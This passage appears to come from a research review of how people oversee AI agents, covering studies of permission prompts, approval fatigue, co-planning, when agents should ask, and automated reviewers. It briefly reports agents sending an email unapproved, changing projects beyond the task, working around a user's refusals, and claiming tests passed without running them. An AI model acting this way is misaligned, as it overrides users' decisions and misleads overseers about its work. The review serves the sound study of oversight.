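| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing files | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

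OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret" and distinguish it from an automation surprise. A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job competently, but wishes it had asked first.

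The researchers describe sending the email as an action that the students had not authorised. That is debatable, because the task was to write *and send* it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a check before it went out in case details needed adding or removing. The instruction covered sending an email without specifying its wording, which students seem to have cared about only when it was too late to change. A similar problem arises on the laptop, where "delete what I don't need" authorises deletion before the user has seen what will be deleted.

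Less serious actions also surprised people. Eight students had not expected OpenClaw to save their schedule as a new file, and one pointed out that it had not mentioned doing so.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others, even when the stakes are moderate. They point out that the assignment check had the highest stakes but the least demand for approval. However, the agent only identified the right file in that task and never submitted it, so the student still controlled the risky step. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

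The results show that one person can trust the same agent to different degrees on different tasks. The study did not measure reliability separately, so it is unclear whether this trust was calibrated, meaning that it matched how reliable the agent was on each task.

### Four kinds of oversight

People with more practice have developed routines for supervising agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and all but one used agents several times a week. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the answers fell into four kinds of oversight.

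Some of the work of overseeing an agent happens before the developer gives it a task. One developer constantly improved a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third had seen videos about such settings but used the defaults. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, partly because they relied on one-off prompts instead of standing instructions. One could not choose the model or the settings because another team had installed the agent.

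In co-planning, the user reads and edits the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The developers also divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, and one sometimes wrote the central part of the code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. Another gave an example of why a rough plan is not enough. If a developer asks for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a stop at T, an agent may simply add T to the route, while a good programmer would realise that the program also needs to know how long the stop will last. The developers found it hard to predict which details an agent would need, and at some point explaining everything takes longer than doing the job.

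The developers rarely watched an agent live. Most did not follow its stated reasoning as it worked, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent was likely to start doing things he had not asked for. Another found that an agent corrected halfway through would not get back on track, so she stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers had little need to watch because they handed over such small tasks. In effect, they avoided the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described, because nobody had to monitor for long. This would be harder with tasks that take an agent several hours.

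The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked, said, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves. One spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they also had to review everything again, since it might have changed other parts of the code.

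### Shortcuts in reviewing

Developers therefore look for ways to review less. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts, each reasonable in some situations and risky in others.

| Shortcut | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | A developer reads the plan and the result, and says, "I don't care what it does in between" | The agent may depart from the plan |
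| Treat passing tests as proof | A developer has the agent run tests because the results are quicker to read than the code | The tests may miss the problem, or the agent may not have run them |
| Skim for anything odd | A developer glances at the names of new functions and asks whether each is needed | A harmful change can have an ordinary name |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | A developer releases a feature in Go, a programming language he did not know a month earlier | The user relies most on the agent where they can check least |

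The measurements in the previous section are relevant to the first two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often departed from their plans, but that this did not predict whether developers later changed the code. Trusting the plan may do little harm if someone only cares whether the code works, but it can seriously mislead someone who needs to know which files the agent touched. An agent's report that tests passed doesn't prove that they did, because the log may contain no test run, as in one of those sessions.

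One developer thought that nobody would need to read an agent's code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. Writing such tests would mean anticipating every requirement, which is the work people avoid by giving an agent a short goal. Such tests are even harder to write outside programming. For example, no test can confirm that an agent tidying a laptop deleted only the videos its owner would not miss.

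Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. This is a better check than asking one agent whether it is sure, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, given how much code an agent can produce in an hour. But we can't tell from the interviews how much the shortcuts weaken oversight, because nobody counted the errors users missed while relying on them.

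### Deciding what an agent may do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies from autumn 2026 on how people decide which agent actions to allow. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading prompts defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

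About three-quarters of participants checked a request more closely if it involved writing, deleting or extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so if it was unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of permission. One interviewee would ask the agent its reason for deleting something and, if the reason was good, preferred to delete it himself. People also considered whether they could undo an action, but few prompts include that information.

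These figures are self-reported and can change a lot with the wording of a question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Nearly three-quarters of the survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Talking for half an hour about how an agent decides when to ask may reveal gaps in understanding that a tick-box question misses.

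The interviews also revealed two problems that more careful reading would not solve. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or another way to do what he had refused. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," he said. Someone who refuses a command that reads a password file might object only to that command or to any approach that needs the password, and a "no" doesn't distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues want permission prompts to let users say which they mean.

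Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, but the agent also changed others. It had stayed within its permissions but gone beyond the task. A permission limits what an agent may do, and people can easily mistake it for a description of what the agent will do.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they check their agents' code and actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance, so careful code reviewers were not clearly more careful about actions. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

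The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without a close look, which may be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command. The figures for particular actions are more useful. Thirty-six per cent often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% often did so even when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. These developers may delegate more, or may prefer to watch the output and interrupt instead of studying each request, but a single survey can't separate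 these explanations.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes to files line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. A diff gives people something concrete to judge, and an approval prompt could do something similar by previewing which files a command will change. The link could also exist because careful people both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely.

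Permission prompts may also miss the problems that lead developers to step in. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than developers had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky command as a reason. Prompts mostly cover individual commands, and a series of harmless commands can still carry out the wrong task.

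The students' trust depended on the task, but in the survey, the autonomy that developers gave their agents varied far more from person to person (27.6% of the variance) than between activities such as testing and planning (2.1%). These findings may not conflict, because the two studies divided up the work differently. Testing or planning can include both harmless and harmful actions, whereas the students' email task ended in one action that nobody could undo. About 70% of the variance in the survey remained unexplained, and some of it may come from individual developers treating activities differently. Together, the results suggest that settings based on the type of action would suit users better than settings based on the type of project.

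### Is a person in the loop enough?

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough for oversight, because people need knowledge, observation and control to intervene effectively. A user who lacks these becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. For example, builders could let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers could give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

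Their evidence comes from the computational biology laboratory where an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Another task there was to work out when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. The agent had to turn the leg's position in each video frame into a speed, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff, and ignore the periods when the fly was not walking. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, quickly tested this kind of analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate.

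Even his test could miss a serious error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate, and the graph looks plausible, but each label is on the wrong frame. If an expert with a good test can miss this, someone who only presses "approve" is unlikely to catch it.

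The laboratory is an unusual place to study oversight, though, because the team's job is to test agents on tasks it designs. The team also examines the results and records afterwards instead of watching the agents work. The cases show what experts can find when they have time to look, but not how scientists supervise agents during ordinary research. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

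The other studies support much of the argument. The person who did not realise that Operator had frozen could have taken over at any time, but saw no reason to. The practitioner whose agent worked around his refusals was in the loop but still lacked control. Many developers could check risky actions but often approved them without looking closely.

The email task fits this account less well, because a student doesn't need to understand how OpenClaw works to read a short email and decide whether to send it. One confirmation step would probably have been enough. Asking a person to confirm can be a good safeguard when the prompt shows everything that matters and the person can judge it. "Delete these 214 unused files?" doesn't meet that standard, but "Send this email?" can if the text is on the screen.

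Knowing about risks also seems to help less than the argument suggests. The developers who had heard of incidents did not approve actions more carefully, and one of Salerno's interviewees, who had three hours to deliver some code, planned to read none of it. This supports the call for employers to provide time, but also suggests that teaching users about risks will achieve little if they are still in a hurry.

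Some users can also make oversight easier themselves, as the developers did by dividing up tasks, writing tests and setting limits. The novices had no such techniques and depended entirely on what the interface showed them, so they would probably gain the most if builders improved the product. None of these studies tested whether the changes that Passi and Singh recommend would help people catch more mistakes.

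### Does surprise fade with experience?

Many of the novices' problems look temporary. By the end of a session, some had begun to treat the agent less like a tool that needed exact commands and more like an assistant. *Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed eight Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris, who met regularly for seven months to discuss how they used ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in internships, consulting and research. From 30 hours of group discussion and about 600 conversations with the models, the researchers found that the students gradually adjusted their expectations and ways of working to fit the models' limits. The students also broke their work into units that the models could process, much as the developers divided up jobs for their agents.

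These students were using chat models, which makes learning easier because a wrong expectation usually leads to a bad answer that the user can read. With an agent, a wrong expectation may lead to a change in a file that the user doesn't open for months, if ever.

Experience helps people guide agents, but it does not end misunderstandings. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said he had learned from experience what an agent usually gets right and wrong, which helped him guide its plans. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had used agents for a median of 12 months, and their most common reason for stepping in was still that the agent had misunderstood the task.

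People may also report fewer surprises because they check less, even if the agent does just as many unwanted things. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then "stopped caring" because the requests all seemed similar.

A study could separate learning from inattention by following the same users for several months and asking them, before each run, what they expect the agent to do. If their predictions matched the log more often over time, they would be learning. If they reported fewer surprises but their predictions did not improve, they would probably be paying less attention. None of these studies did this. Such a study would also have to account for updates to the agent, which can suddenly make a correct prediction wrong.

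### Whose habits these are

Excluding the laboratory fieldwork, the sessions and interviews about agents covered 102 people. Fifty-five of them were software practitioners or computer science students, and both surveys recruited only people who work with software. Researchers' knowledge of everyday oversight therefore comes almost entirely from people who can read a command and are used to checking code. Someone using an agent to tidy a laptop may never have seen a diff and has no tests to run.

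Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more difficulty. The novices' sessions support this, but developers may not always have the advantage. For example, a parent can recognise a valuable family video more easily than a developer can spot a subtle fault in thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

Small samples are good for finding kinds of behaviour but poor for measuring how common they are. If one user in 20 has a habit, there is a 42% chance that a random sample of 17 users will include nobody with it (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42). Salerno and colleagues stopped at 18 interviews because no new themes had come up in the last two. That suggests they had heard the main themes among people like their interviewees, half of whom worked in Sweden, but it is weak evidence about other groups.

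The surveys are larger, but they also rely on volunteers. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones, including some that appeared to come from bots. This screening was sensible but may have removed some real developers and missed some fake ones.

People also can't report mistakes they never noticed. A developer who approved a harmful command without reading it, and never discovered the damage, would describe that session as a success. In experiments, researchers can plant known errors or risky requests and count how many people miss them.

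## Experiments on mental models, shared planning and steering

Experiments only partly support the idea that people catch more of an agent's mistakes when they understand the agent or help to plan and steer its work.

### Teaching people how the system works

To test the value of understanding a writing assistant, Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave each of them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job using one. When a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had set it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

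Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, meant to give them a structural model. They learned that a language model writes a set of suggestions, that the software filters them, and that the text already in the letter affects what the model writes next. This group did better on a short test of how the assistant worked, so the longer video had improved their understanding.

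This group's letters contained more mistakes per word, although the researchers had expected fewer. The difference was moderate, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The group also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how relevant, clear and appropriate in tone their letters were.

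Participants in both groups noticed the assistant's mistakes, so the longer video did not simply leave people unaware of them. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, which led people to rely on it too much. People who saw the longer video found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but that difference disappeared after a correction for testing several ratings at once. When told that the software filters its suggestions, people may also have assumed that it checks them for quality, although the filter only removed duplicates and blocked content.

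This result may not be reliable. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. In the main study, this share was higher after the longer video, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that watched the shorter video and 42% of the group that watched the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this imbalance explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they did not report the same check for mistakes in the finished letters.

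Knowing how a language model works also doesn't help anyone spot a misspelled word. It could help more with mistakes that follow from how a system works, such as a deletion that a filter on the text of commands fails to catch. Structural explanations may therefore still be useful for agents, but the experiment gives designers a good reason to test whether an explanation helps people catch errors, not just whether they understand it. Telling users that "a second model reviews every command" could make them less careful unless they are also told what the second model tends to miss.

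### Letting people edit the plan and the actions

Users can also get involved in the work itself. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people recruited online use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The researchers compared four arrangements, with about 60 people in each:

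- the agent planned and acted alone;
- the agent planned alone, but the user approved or changed each action;
- the user could edit the plan, after which the agent acted alone;
- the user could edit the plan and also approve or change each action.

People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who supervised the actions could let the agent proceed, give it written feedback, or choose a different action themselves. Most of them used these options, and 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one.

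Three of the tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) came with flawed plans, and the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) came with correct ones. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

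| Arrangement | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| User supervises actions | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| User edits plan | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| User does both | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

The experiment confirmed none of the researchers' four predictions, which were that each kind of involvement would improve both trust and results. The differences in final results were too small to rule out chance, and calibrated trust was almost identical in all four groups.

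A score of 50% is no better than someone would get by trusting every plan, because half the original plans were flawed. Averaged across tasks, participants in the two groups that could not edit plans trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing even when they were wrong. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

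Some of the flaws were hard for an ordinary user to see. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always skipped a transaction unless someone split the step. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, only 10% to 13% of people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions done correctly. The plan would have looked reasonable to anyone who read it as instructions for a person. To see the problem, users had to remember how the agent would turn the plan into actions. Rismani and colleagues' task did not require this kind of structural knowledge.

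Editing also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own but only 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. People who know they are supposed to check something may feel they should change it. The agent could also misread an edit that a human colleague would have understood.

Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who supervised the actions still got a correct result only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. They could compare an actual itinerary with what they had asked for, which is easier than predicting what a plan will lead to.

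Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. Their trust was no better matched to the quality of the plan or the result, so their lower confidence is not evidence of better judgement. People with more experience of automated assistants had worse calibrated trust in the results, although the correlation was weak.

The agent in He and colleagues' study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that got a third of the results wrong even when it had a top-rated plan. Current agents would make fewer of these errors, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may stay valid for longer, since a newer model's flawed plan could be at least as convincing. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people had rated as riskier, so the study can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from that of higher stakes.

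### Changing the plan after work has started

Participants in He and colleagues' study could not return to the plan once the agent had started. One wanted to work in a loop instead: "plan, test, observe, back to planning". In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a system around this idea for scientists exploring research literature.

In Cocoa, the user highlights a question in a document and the agent proposes several plans. The chosen plan appears in the document as an editable list. Each step belongs to either the agent or the user. For example, the agent might find topics, the user might pick a few important papers, and the agent might then search for related papers. The user can run the whole plan or one step at a time, correct a step's results, and rerun the later steps. If an edit makes the remaining steps pointless, the system proposes new ones.

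Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window on unfinished questions from their own projects. Both systems used the same model and search tools. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated chat higher. They found the two about equally easy to use and equally useful.

Participants spent 54% of the session reading the agent's output with chat, compared with 34% with Cocoa. They spent 3% of the session prompting the agent to correct results with chat, and 15% improving results or doing steps themselves with Cocoa. They edited about a third of the steps they completed (28 of 86). Several chose to run one step at a time so that an early error would not spread.

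These results are good evidence that people will intervene more when intervening is easy. They don't show that intervening led to better research, because the study didn't measure the accuracy of the final results. The chat window also had no editable plan, so the comparison can't show whether users steered more because of the plan, the ability to correct intermediate results, or both. The researchers say another useful comparison would be an agent with a plan that users must review before it starts.

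People also divided the work differently once they had more time. During the 90-minute sessions, most assigned every step to the agent, even those the system had reserved for them, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and deciding the direction of the research. A short experiment can therefore mislead researchers about how much people want to delegate.

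During the week, one researcher could not tell whether the agent was using material from other plans in the document. It was, but the screen did not show this. Three researchers wanted to see what information each step relied on.

Literature searches suit this way of working because repeating a search does no harm. On a laptop, the agent could similarly list large folders, let the user correct the list, and revise its plan. Once it starts deleting files, returning to an earlier step doesn't bring them back. A co-planning system for such work would need to finish the reversible steps first and stop before the irreversible ones.

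*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes in chat, but must accept it before work begins. While the agents work, the user can pause them, or take control of the browser and hand it back. Afterwards, the user can inspect the trace.

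Writing the plan in plain language was a compromise. A program could specify exactly what should happen in every case, but few users could read it. A plain-language plan can be easy to read but leave unclear what the agent will do, as in the currency task in He and colleagues' study.

Mozannar and colleagues hypothesise that co-planning can expose misunderstandings early, draw on the user's knowledge, use the user's planning skills, and let the user watch the agent less closely afterwards. Their example of drawing on the user's knowledge is a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can correct the plan before any time is wasted.

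The fourth benefit is doubtful because watching less closely is reasonable only if the plan is sound and the agent follows it. Participants in He and colleagues' study trusted good and bad plans equally, and the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. Accepting a plan helps settle what the user wants, but it is a poor reason to stop watching the agent when it takes actions such as deleting files.

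### Doing the task or handing it over

Users of ordinary software may soon choose between clicking a button and asking an agent to do the same thing. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026, *Delegating or Doing?*) studied this choice with a web application for managing posts and user accounts. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the normal pages and buttons. A second could also ask an assistant to do the work, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

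People in the third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 8.1 for those who could choose freely and 10.0 for those without the assistant. But they saved no measurable time. Average times ranged from 47 to 52 seconds, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The time people saved by clicking less probably went into writing requests, waiting for the assistant and checking the results.

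Dizon and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that people would use the assistant less for riskier operations. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for tasks that only involved looking something up, and 0.25 per task that changed existing information. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much people used the assistant. Even in the group told to rely on it, some students hardly used it.

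Wu and colleagues' survey of developers also found that the person mattered more than the activity. People can hand over a deletion and still want to confirm it, so both results are consistent with the OpenClaw students' wish to approve an email before it went out. Counting messages doesn't show whether a request was careful, and the students were deleting records in a test application, where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

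After the assistant changed something, the application usually opened the relevant page, so the user could see the stored data and not just the assistant's message. The experiment did not compare versions with and without this safeguard, so we don't know whether it helps people catch mistakes. Dizon and colleagues recommend previews, confirmations and undo for actions taken through an assistant, because designers can't rely on users to do the risky ones themselves. That seems sensible, although their evidence about risk is weak.

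### When an agent should ask

Many of the people in the interviews and usability sessions wanted agents to ask more questions, but too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed a way to decide when a program should ask. His example was LookOut, which read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

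The calculation starts with four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome gets a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

not acting = *p* × *u*(don't act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(don't act, unwanted)

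The program should act when the first number is larger. Let *W* be the cost of acting wrongly, which is *u*(don't act, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). Let *M* be the cost of failing to act, which is *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(don't act, wanted). The two expected utilities are equal when *p* × *M* = (1 − *p*) × *W*, which gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose the laptop agent finds a 40 GB folder of old video, which it could delete permanently or move to an external disk. The utilities below are invented, but they reflect how much worse it is to lose a wedding video than to have a cluttered disk.

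| Outcome | Deleting the folder | Moving the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts, and the user wanted it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent doesn't act, but the user wanted it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Agent doesn't act, and the user didn't want it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent acts, but the user didn't want it | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Cost of acting wrongly (*W*) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cost of failing to act (*M*) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Threshold (*p*\*) | 99% | 50% |

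An agent that is 90% sure the user would want each action should therefore move the folder but not delete it. The threshold for sending it to the Trash would be much closer to the threshold for moving it, as long as nothing empties the Trash before the user notices.

A third option is to ask the user. Suppose the time and distraction of a question reduce the value of the outcome by 0.002, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth 0.998, whatever the user wants. By the same arithmetic, the agent should ask about deleting the folder whenever *p* is between 20% and about 99.8%, but ask about moving it only when *p* is between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, it should leave the folder alone without asking. A fixed rule such as "ask if you are less than 80% sure" would therefore produce about the right number of questions about moving files but far too few about deleting them.

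The calculation depends on numbers that an agent may not have. One is how much the user would mind losing a particular folder, which the agent often doesn't know. Another is a probability that is accurate even close to 100%. An agent that is right 95% of the time when it reports 99.9% confidence would delete many folders it should have asked about. The calculation also assumes that users answer correctly, which becomes less realistic as questions pile up, because people start approving without reading.

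Agents don't seem to follow the rule reliably on their own, since those that Ji and colleagues tested hardly became more cautious when the stakes were high. A harness could compensate by setting the threshold for asking by type of action, so that the agent always asks before deleting something permanently.

Magentic-UI's designers wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, so once work has started, the lead agent asks the user for clarification or help only after other agents have failed. This rule helps when a web page won't load. But if an agent confidently misjudges which folder is old and deletes it, the deletion succeeds, so nothing prompts the lead agent to ask. Mozannar and colleagues admit that they chose the rule's wording through informal use because there was no clear record of when an interruption would have been right.

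None of the experiments described here varied how often the agent asked questions, so the case for clarifying questions rests on users' stated wishes, agents' tendency to guess, and calculations like Horvitz's, which show when a question would be worth asking if people answered it well. An experiment could test the case directly by giving people the same tasks with agents that never ask, always ask, or ask according to a threshold, and counting both unwanted actions and questions.

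Horvitz also suggested that a program do less when it is unsure, so that it needs to ask fewer questions. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, a laptop agent could move files it is unsure about to a folder called "probably unneeded" and let the user delete them.

### Showing reliability and reading back assumptions

Users could judge when to step in if they knew which tasks an agent was likely to get wrong. Gu proposes showing them this before work begins. The system would identify the type of request, let the user correct it, and recommend the model that people had most often preferred for that type. If people comparing models on that type of request had often called a tie, the system would treat the task as risky and add safeguards, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the work.

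Gu did not test this display with users or agents. Using the measures as warnings also has problems. People's preference for a chatbot's answer doesn't measure how often an agent deletes the wrong file, and a tie may mean that both models answered an easy question perfectly. Records of completed and failed actions would be a better basis for warnings. Gu acknowledges that a high score could make people rely on a model too much, and Rismani and colleagues' experiment raises the same concern.

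Pu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a different kind of information with users. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents every day about the minutes they spend waiting for an agent to finish. Ten often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, and one participant had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's trace hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work and then had trouble returning to the task.

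The researchers then built Sidecar, an assistant that sits beside the agent's chat and reads the trace as it grows. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user's request left open, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to work out how many dishes to prepare. It also suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask it questions and draft their next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the work. Several people liked this because they could think aloud without triggering an unwanted action.

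Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web applications with and without Sidecar. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, down from 35%. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how involved they felt in the agent's work rose from 3.5 to 5, and their rating for how scattered their attention felt fell from 6 to 3. But their rating for mental effort also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

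Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised from its notes that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared. Others noticed gaps in their own requests. This is promising because agents tend to guess when a decision is left open. However, the researchers did not plant errors or count how many unwanted decisions people missed, so the study doesn't establish that Sidecar improves error detection. Five participants also said that novelty affected how much they used it.

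The right level of detail depends on the user. A designer without a coding background did not find a note about an algorithm useful but wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. Someone clearing files off a laptop would probably learn much more from "the agent is treating anything you haven't opened for a year as unneeded" than from a list of commands.

A list of decisions can also be wrong or incomplete, since another language model writes it. Sidecar links its notes to the evidence behind them so users can check them, but many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. Someone making a video can read a note after the agent has acted and ask for another version. But if the agent might delete a user's photos, the user needs to read the note before the first deletion, so the harness would have to pause the agent until the user responded.

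## Experiments on approving actions and checking finished work

A permission prompt lets the user stop an agent's mistake before it happens. If the user approves the mistake, they can then catch it only by checking the finished work. Researchers have tested both kinds of checking by planting unwanted actions or errors and counting how many people caught them.

### Permission prompts and their alternatives

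A typical approval prompt shows a command and lets the user allow it once, allow similar commands from now on, or refuse. Zhong and colleagues point out that such prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt might show `rm -r ~/Movies/export_old`. A user who knows the command can tell that it permanently deletes a folder, but not how many videos the folder holds or whether copies exist elsewhere.

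A single request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of approval prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). Users pay less attention when they have to answer so many, which is called approval fatigue. Designers can reduce the number of prompts by having users decide at a different time or by letting software decide.

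| Design | When the user decides | On the laptop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Before each action | "Delete this folder?" | The user stops reading |
| Standing rules | In advance, for a whole type of action | "Never delete anything in Photos" | A rule may not fit a later case |
| Plan approval | Once, before work starts | The user accepts a list of folders to clear | The agent may depart from the plan |
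| Isolated workspace | When choosing what the agent can reach | The agent works on a copy of the Downloads folder | The agent can't do work that needs anything outside |
| Automated reviewer | Only when the reviewer passes a decision back | A second model blocks the deletion of a photo folder | The reviewer may misjudge what the user wants |

Many products combine these designs. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during the work, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 accepted written rules. The limits tended to loosen over time because users kept clicking "always allow" and nothing reversed those permissions. Plain-language rules often worked only if the agent's own model followed them. None of the 21 systems relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

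### How an automated reviewer decides

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer is a separate use of a language model, which checks most commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder before they happen. Reading files doesn't require review. Editing files inside the project doesn't either, because programmers can usually inspect and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions. A folder of family photos usually has no such history, so exempting edits from review would be riskier there.

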